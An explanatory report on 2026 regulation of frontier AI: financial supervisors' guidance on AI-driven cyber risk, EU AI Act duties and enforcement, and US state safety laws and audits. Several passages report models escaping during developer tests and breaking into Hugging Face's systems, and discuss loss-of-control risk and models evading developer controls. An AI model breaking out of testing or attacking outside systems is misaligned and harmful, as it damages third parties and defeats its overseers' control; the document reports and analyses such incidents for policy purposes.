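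The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate national supervisors of banking, insurance and securities markets, issued guidance for other financial firms. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), published on 31 July, encouraged firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage attacks. An annex listed possible measures but created no additional requirements, and the ESAs expected a small firm to do less than a large, interconnected one.

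### New York and Washington

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the state, issued two letters on 21 May. One covered frontier models, and the other covered what firms should do whenever the cyber threat rises. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026) explain in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* that neither letter created legal requirements, but both signalled that the department expected firms to take concrete steps.

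The DFS is unusual because, unlike the FCA, it also has a role in regulating the companies that build frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), amendments to New York's RAISE Act give the DFS rulemaking, oversight and enforcement authority over how large frontier developers govern risk. MultiState, by contrast, says that only attorneys general enforce the state laws.

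US federal regulators were more hesitant about how their existing guidance applied to AI. On 17 April the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. They excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. APRA also saw AI changing rapidly, but told firms that its existing framework already required them to manage AI risks. The American guidance, however, covered banks' own models, not defence against attackers.

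### How one flaw could reach many banks

A bank can follow all this advice and still fail because of a supplier it shares with its competitors. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, explains this danger most fully in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, adopted on 25 June 2026 and published on 7 July.

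Banks use many of the same operating systems, cloud companies and open-source components. This can be sensible for each bank, since a large supplier may have better security than a small one. But someone who uses a model to find a flaw in a shared product may be able to attack many banks in the same way.

Banks used to have more time to respond. Researchers rarely found such flaws, and usually gave the software's maker 90 days to fix one before making the flaw public. Writing a working exploit took experts days or weeks. The ESRB estimates that frontier models can now write one in minutes or hours, so an attacker could attack many banks before they have installed a fix, or before one exists.

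Patches can themselves disrupt services. The ESRB warns that if critical patches arrive faster than banks can test them, banks may have to choose between remaining exposed and testing less. If many banks test less, one faulty patch could interrupt services at all of them, even without an attack.

The ESAs encouraged firms to investigate automated patching for high-risk systems and work towards extending it to backup and disaster-recovery systems. This would remove flaws from the backups, but it could send a faulty patch to the systems a bank needs when its main ones fail. The ESAs therefore recommended automated testing, fallback plans and a way to reverse a patch.

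Failures at many banks at once are much worse than the same number spread over several years. If one bank's payments stop working, its customers may be able to use an account elsewhere, and other banks can keep paying each other. People and businesses may have no alternative if most banks' payments stop at once.

A bank cannot see this risk by looking only at itself; only someone who can look across the whole system can. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is about one in 20 million. If every outage would instead come from the same shared supplier, there is a 2% chance that all 50 banks have one together. In both cases, each bank's own risk is 2%, and the average across the group is one outage a year.

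### How strong the case is

HKMA's *Joint Circular on the Cross-Sectoral Cyber Mapping Exercise* (2026) describes how four Hong Kong regulators mapped the business and technology connections of more than 50 financial firms. They found no major, previously unknown source of systemic cyber risk. The largest hubs were familiar ones, such as cloud companies and data centres.

The regulators found that firms had chosen similar network equipment and security software, including tools that control administrators' accounts. A flaw in such a tool could be especially useful to an attacker, since these accounts can change almost anything. The regulators stressed that these shared choices did not mean the suppliers were unsafe. Their map is good evidence that firms depend on the same suppliers, but it doesn't show how likely those suppliers are to fail. They also completed it in March, before Anthropic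 announced Mythos Preview.

The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). These ratings are expert judgements, not measured probabilities. The ESRB expects frontier models to strengthen defences eventually, but thinks attackers will benefit more in the short to medium term.

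Many financial firms could come to depend on the same frontier models, since only a few developers make them. Those developers in turn depend on cloud companies. If most banks used the same model to check their software, they might all overlook the same flaws, and an outage at the developer could interrupt all their checks at once. APRA found that some firms already relied heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested how they would replace a critical provider.

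Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that in July the more immediate problem for euro-area banks was their lack of access to some of the most capable models, including Mythos. The ESRB called for measures to give the EU access, and warned that helping only certain institutions or countries would fragment the single market. Wider access would help banks find flaws in their systems, but also make them more dependent on a few developers outside the EU.

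A bank has limited power to inspect a large supplier, so some authorities inspect suppliers directly. The ESAs, which oversee critical technology suppliers under DORA, have asked them how they are handling frontier AI and expect to examine their preparedness in 2027. In the United States, the OCC can examine certain services that other companies provide to banks, according to its *2026 Cybersecurity Report* (2026).

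Suppliers and attackers work across borders, so national authorities can address only part of the risk. The ESAs referred readers to an International Monetary Fund article of 7 May on AI-fuelled cyberattacks and financial stability, and the FCA recommended a statement by the G7's cyber experts. Buch wrote that the ECB was promoting coordination through the G7, the Basel Committee (which sets global banking standards) and the Financial Stability Board (which brings together financial authorities from major economies).

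### What the authorities asked for

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Firms covered | New binding rules | Deadline | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRA | 30 April | All firms it regulates | No | None | Controls lagging behind AI use |
| ASIC | 8 May | All licensees and market participants | No | None | Small weaknesses combining into serious incidents |
| HKMA | 2 June | All authorised institutions | No | None | Faster attacks, including through suppliers |
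| ECB | 7 July | Significant euro-area banks | No; request based on DORA | Action plan by 31 October | Less time between finding and exploiting a flaw |
| MAS and ABS | 28 July | Taskforce for the financial sector | No | None | Automated attacks at scale |
| ESAs | 31 July | Financial firms across the EU | No | None | Flaws in shared infrastructure |

None of these authorities set a deadline for fixing flaws. A single deadline would be hard to justify, because some flaws are much more dangerous than others.

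The authorities differ in how soon they would learn that a firm had read their letter and done nothing. A large euro-area bank would miss the October deadline, and its supervisors would know at once. ASIC asked firms to discuss its letter at their boards, but it might learn that a firm had not done so only if it later asked for the minutes. The HKMA could find out through a recovery test, if it selected the bank for one. The FCA asked for no replies, so it might not find out until a supervisor visited or an attack succeeded.

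## The European Union's legal duties for developers

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers, and the European Commission can enforce them. Financial supervisors, by contrast, could tell thousands of firms to prepare for a dangerous model but had no power over how its developer tested, secured or released it.

One argument for placing legal duties on developers is that they are in the best position to prevent harm. A developer knows what a model can do before anyone else, and before release can change the model, delay it or limit who gets it. After release, every bank and hospital has to defend itself separately.

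Competition is the reason to make the duties binding. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a law that binds both reduces that disadvantage. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that competition was now so fierce that companies might release products they hadn't tested enough, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The people at risk also may not be the developer's customers. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the test during which OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

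There is also some evidence that developers withhold information when nobody can compel them to share it. The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models during their first year, which ended in August 2026. In March 2026, an official at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official had an interest in stronger powers for the office, but anyone can check whether a public summary is missing.

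Binding duties don't replace the defences that supervisors recommend, because an attacker may use a model that EU law cannot reach.

### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines define these as models that were trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

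These developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. A bank building a loan assistant, for example, would want to know which languages the model handles badly.

They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets companies mine published text and data unless the copyright owner has opted out. They must also publish a summary of their training material. The European Commission wants the summary to describe both public and private datasets and to list the large public ones. A novelist could then learn that a developer had used a certain collection of books and check whether it included their novel.

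Developers of systemic-risk models, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations, have all these duties and several more. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (organised attempts to make it misbehave or help with something dangerous), and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Security matters because someone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

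Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that some models released under an open licence are exempt from documentation duties, but not from the rules on copyright and training summaries. Systemic-risk models get no exemption, even if they are open.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts provided much of this detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 after consultations with developers, researchers and others. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

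A developer that follows this chapter first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. It then applies the framework to each model, as in this invented example of a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

**Identify the risks.** The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
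- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to change the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people by deception

The developer must also look for other risks, including threats to public health and fundamental rights. It then describes how each might lead to harm. In one scenario from the example, a criminal with little training uses the model to break into a hospital network.

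To set acceptance levels, the developer defines tiers of risk, normally based on what a model can do, and decides which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards. For cyber risk, the lowest tier might cover models that help experts exploit known flaws. The next might cover models that can complete an attack on a small, undefended network by themselves, and the highest might cover models that can successfully attack a well-defended company. The developer must leave a safety margin because its tests could underestimate what the model can do.

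To evaluate a model, testers try to draw out its full ability, using the tools a capable attacker would have. Mythos Preview was still improving when the AI Security Institute's tests reached their token limit, so a developer that stops testing too early could put its model in too low a tier. The Code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the developer can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed. The developer combines the test results with other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

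If the example model reaches the middle tier, the developer could mitigate the risk by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it, or releasing it first to a small group of defenders. The developer also needs to secure the model against theft by outsiders and its own staff. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the developer must not release the model.

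The developer sends the AI Office a model report that describes the evaluations and safeguards and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. It normally does so by the time of release, then keeps monitoring the model and updates the report when the risks change materially.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale, so this is not a licensing system like the one for medicines. Developers also set their own acceptance levels, so one could release a model that another would hold back while both follow the Code. The Code does require a written justification, which the AI Office can challenge.

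### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't change a developer's duties. Meta has the same obligations as Google for a model of the same class. Signing does change how a company proves that it complies. For a signatory, the Commission will mainly check whether the company is following the Code. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

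Signatories to the Code do not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Breaking the Code is not automatically illegal, but a signatory that did so would have to show that it was meeting the Act's requirements in some other way.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for enforcement, and says they will continue and may intensify. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also had stronger powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

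The European Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access. It can then require the developer to fix the problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

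Fines for developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. According to Mondaq, developers can also face the same maximum fine for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

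An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets the Commission's enforcement procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its rules on how evaluators get access to a model and how a company can see the Commission's file and respond to preliminary findings. These protections make arbitrary fines less likely, but they also make a fine within weeks of an incident unlikely. The Commission's power to restrict a model matters more in an emergency, though a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

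People who work for a developer can report violations to the AI Office confidentially through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the procedure. For example, a bank that builds an assistant on another company's model could use this channel if the developer refused to explain the model's limits.

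### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it requested information from AI companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both give this date. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

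The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told TVN24 that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 others on copyright and training data. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures are more convincing because they fit the total that the Commission's spokesman gave.

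According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, the Commission's safety questions covered how developers would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

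The copyright group consisted of companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues, so the cooperative approach had failed with them.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding.

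By early December the Commission had announced no findings, fines or restrictions. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents during the autumn. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

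### Models that escape during testing

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could complicate any such case, because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing itself. But the official said the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

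This reading has a weakness, because precautions against an escape have to be in place before it happens, which is when the official says the rules don't apply. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* also cites this provision. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

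The companies could reply that a general duty to assess risks does not override a specific exemption for testing. If the courts agreed, EU law would barely regulate a model during testing, when its developer understands it least.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The package mainly delayed the rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as assessing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with these rules were late.

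The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. Before the law passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the proposed delay would not affect these powers. The package also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

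| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those developers; labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate abusive sexual content |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition period for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
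| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The AI Act already requires the developer of a new frontier model to document it and assess its systemic risks. If a bank uses that model to decide which customers get loans, the Act's high-risk rules for the lending system do not start until December 2027. For now, the Act does more to address the risk that the model helps a hacker than the risk that it unfairly refuses someone a loan, though other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

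### Cost, delay and staffing

Critics of the Act say it will make European companies less competitive and slow innovation. These fears have held back its implementation, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The article also says the Commission had yet to decide whether to regulate more heavily, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

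Virkkunen replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. This may be true of banks and hospitals, which are reluctant to buy products they can't assess, but neither she nor the critics gave figures for the benefits and costs they claimed. The direct cost of the safety duties is probably modest for a company that can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, especially one that already has a safety framework. The harm would be more serious if developers delayed releasing models in Europe or didn't release them there at all. European banks would then have to defend themselves without tools that their attackers might get elsewhere.

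Other critics think the Commission is moving too slowly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission replies that its dialogues with developers had already improved their practices before August 2026. That may be true of the companies that took part, but the 20 or so that received the copyright questions had not taken part.

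In June, Virkkunen told Axios that the Act did not need updating for AI agents (*5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). She is probably right about the general duties, since a developer must assess loss of control whether its model answers questions or operates a computer. But the hacking incidents expose a gap in the exemption for testing, and the compute threshold dates from 2023.

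The hardest objection to answer is that the AI Office has too few staff. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but in late September the New York Times reported that the safety unit still had about 40. If all 40 worked only on the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, about four people would have to read each company's reports, check its tests and follow every new release. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

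The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. These outside advisers can improve the office's judgement, but they work part-time and cannot replace staff who can spend weeks testing a model. Virkkunen has acknowledged that evaluation is getting harder and needs expertise and enough time.

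The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise. In a November open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

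## Developer safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Laws in California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers publish their own safety policies and follow them, and no state agency has to approve a model before release. This requires less of state officials than the EU's approach, which depends on officials who can judge whether a developer's tests and safeguards are good enough.

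### The case for the state model

A company can quietly drop a voluntary safety policy when a competitor gets ahead. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, said in KAXE's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025) that the Act was based largely on promises AI companies had already made. He wanted to stop them from going back on those promises, and didn't think it was burdensome to require what they had already said they would do.

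The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Act in March 2026, gives another reason. The legislature found that some developers' disclosures were too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public. If every large developer has to cover the same subjects, researchers and customers can compare the policies and see which company promises least.

This approach also suits a field in which experts disagree about how to measure danger. Under the state laws, the developer writes the policy, since it knows its model best, and officials only have to decide whether the developer followed it. A licensing system would require officials to decide how safe a model must be, and developers would have to wait for that decision. Protecting employees matters because they are often the first to know when a developer hasn't followed its policy.

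California chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and convened experts to suggest an alternative. SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "very light-touch". Bores described his New York bill in similar terms in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). Developers had commented on several drafts of the bill since August 2024, but some investors and technology companies still lobbied against it.

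Illinois followed in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

### Which companies and which disasters

All three laws use the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and most of their duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois count the revenue of affiliates too. A start-up with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue would therefore have light duties, unless a much bigger company controlled it.

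The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, if the developer spent at least $5 million on distillation, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). This provision would have closed one of the gaps in compute thresholds, but the final law left it out.

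The laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

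- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight matters for banks. If criminals used a model to find flaws in a payment network, directed the attack themselves and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because the model acted under human oversight. If they had started an AI agent and left it to work alone, the same attack would probably count.

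The requirement for a single incident also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as thousands of separate frauds. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### What developers must publish

The most important document is the safety framework, which only large developers need. In New York and Illinois, it must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Morrison Foerster's lawyers treat New York's requirements as identical to California's, although New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail".

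Developers must review their frameworks every year. A developer can change its framework, and even weaken it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. Large developers in New York and Illinois will have to send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The state laws are clearer about internal models than the EU's AI Act, whose exemption for testing leaves room for dispute about models not yet on the market.

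The other main document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how involved outside evaluators were. It can put this in the system card that developers often publish with a model, so the extra work may be small.

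Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must generally describe what they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

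New York and Illinois add a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in either state unless it files a statement about its ownership and contacts and pays a share of the law's administrative costs. Filing does not depend on whether the model is safe, so the requirement only loosely resembles a licence.

### Protection for staff

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test. California protects employees who report safety violations, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Its drafters removed one before the legislature passed the bill, and Bores's office said that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. The omission may matter less because most major developers are based in California.

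Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* specifically protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation or a substantial danger to state or federal authorities, or to someone in the company who can deal with it. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the investigation. Directors and officers see these reports every quarter, except reports that accuse them personally.

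An engineer who works on something else could also learn of a violation, so Illinois amended its general whistleblower law to bar any employer from retaliating against an employee who reports a breach of the Act in good faith.

### Penalties, dates and enforcement so far

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of the year's total. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of turnover, which is 200 times as much.

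New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The lower limits in the enacted laws make them depend more on developers' concern for their reputations. A developer could lose customers if a court ruled that it had broken its own safety policy, but one willing to take that risk would have little to fear from the fine.

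In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law but would not face these fines.

The attorneys general sue for these fines, but New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency can impose smaller penalties, after a hearing, on developers that don't register properly. Lawyers have described enforcement differently because New York's attorney general sues over the main violations, while the DFS writes rules, collects reports and enforces the registration requirements.

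| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
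| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The duty to have a framework starts in Illinois on 1 January 2028, though law firms have disagreed about whether it starts in 2027 or 2028. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but section 10(a), which contains the framework duty, opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that some duties start a year after the rest.

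From January 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise assessments the developer made under its framework. Because of the delay, Illinois will not require the developer to have a framework until a year later. This should cause few problems, since developers covered by California's law must already have one.

Of the three laws, only California's was in force in 2026, so only California's attorney general could have taken enforcement action by early December. The first annual reports on safety incidents are due in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. The reports will combine and anonymise incidents, so readers may not be able to tell which developer was responsible for an incident.

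### Illinois's annual audit

From 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither California nor New York requires this.

**Who may audit.** The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer.

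The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with all of section 10. The audit covers the contents of the framework, whether the developer followed it, the transparency reports, the summaries about internal use and the ban on misleading statements.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model's hacking abilities before release, but then releases a model before they have finished. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may insist that the auditor reads it on the premises and takes no copies. If the breach is material, the auditor must describe it, explain why it happened and recommend improvements where appropriate. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. This assessment might show whether the early release was an isolated mistake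 or whether managers could overrule the safety team.

Apart from the auditor, only the developer automatically gets the full audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still make the redactions the Act allows.

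This is a serious weakness because the developer makes the first decision about what to hide, and the most worrying findings may be the easiest to justify hiding on security grounds. The Act does exempt any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes get one. It does not specify how, though a lawsuit is one possibility.

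The attorney general could sue over the early release in March because the developer failed to comply with its own framework. A developer can also be fined for not having an audit, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing one, so the first audit reports could appear well after January 2028.

### Why New York has no audit

New York's original bill also required an annual audit. According to Whistleblower Network News, an independent auditor would have checked compliance, and developers would have had to report the results and their training costs to the attorney general. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. MultiState attributes the removal to concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits.

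Cost is a weak objection to audits for companies that have more than $500 million in revenue and can afford to train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, backed the Illinois law, according to MLex (2026). Their support does not prove that audits work, since established companies may find such rules easier to follow than newer competitors do. Whether audits work is a more serious concern, because auditors have no agreed standard for judging a frontier model's safety.

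Governor Kathy Hochul made other changes after the legislature dropped the audit. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. The final deal removed a ban on releasing models that the developer had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the legislature had defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

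Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* argued during the negotiations that the main effect of copying California's law would be to let a second attorney general punish violations. This was a fair criticism of Hochul's opening proposal, but the final law also created a developer-funded specialist office in the DFS. The office can require more reporting and publication without a new law. For example, it could ask developers to send it their frameworks, but this power probably would not let it bring back mandatory audits.

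### California's auditor laws

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee the scheme from 1 January 2027. The organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. CIO Dive reported that the companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

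California will keep a register of vetted auditors but will not require developers to hire one. Illinois does require developers to hire an auditor, and a developer could choose a firm from California's register, which would give the public some evidence that the firm was qualified. But Illinois keeps no list of approved auditors and does not require developers to use California's, so a developer could still choose a less demanding firm.

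SB 813 could also lead to tougher assessments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill and said the verification organisations would be able to judge whether a model exceeds minimum legal requirements. Technology trade associations opposed that version, while AI safety groups supported it.

### Could a weak policy pass an audit?

The main objection to this model is that punishing a company for breaking its own policy gives it a reason to promise very little. Josephine Schwab, a researcher with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, makes this argument about New York in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, but the same incentive exists in Illinois.

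For example, one developer promises to run 20 tests on each model and to delay the release if the model fails any of them. It runs 19, and the auditor reports a violation. Its competitor promises only to run "appropriate tests" and let a manager decide. It runs three and gets a clean report. The first developer has been much more careful, but gets the worse audit and may have to pay a fine.

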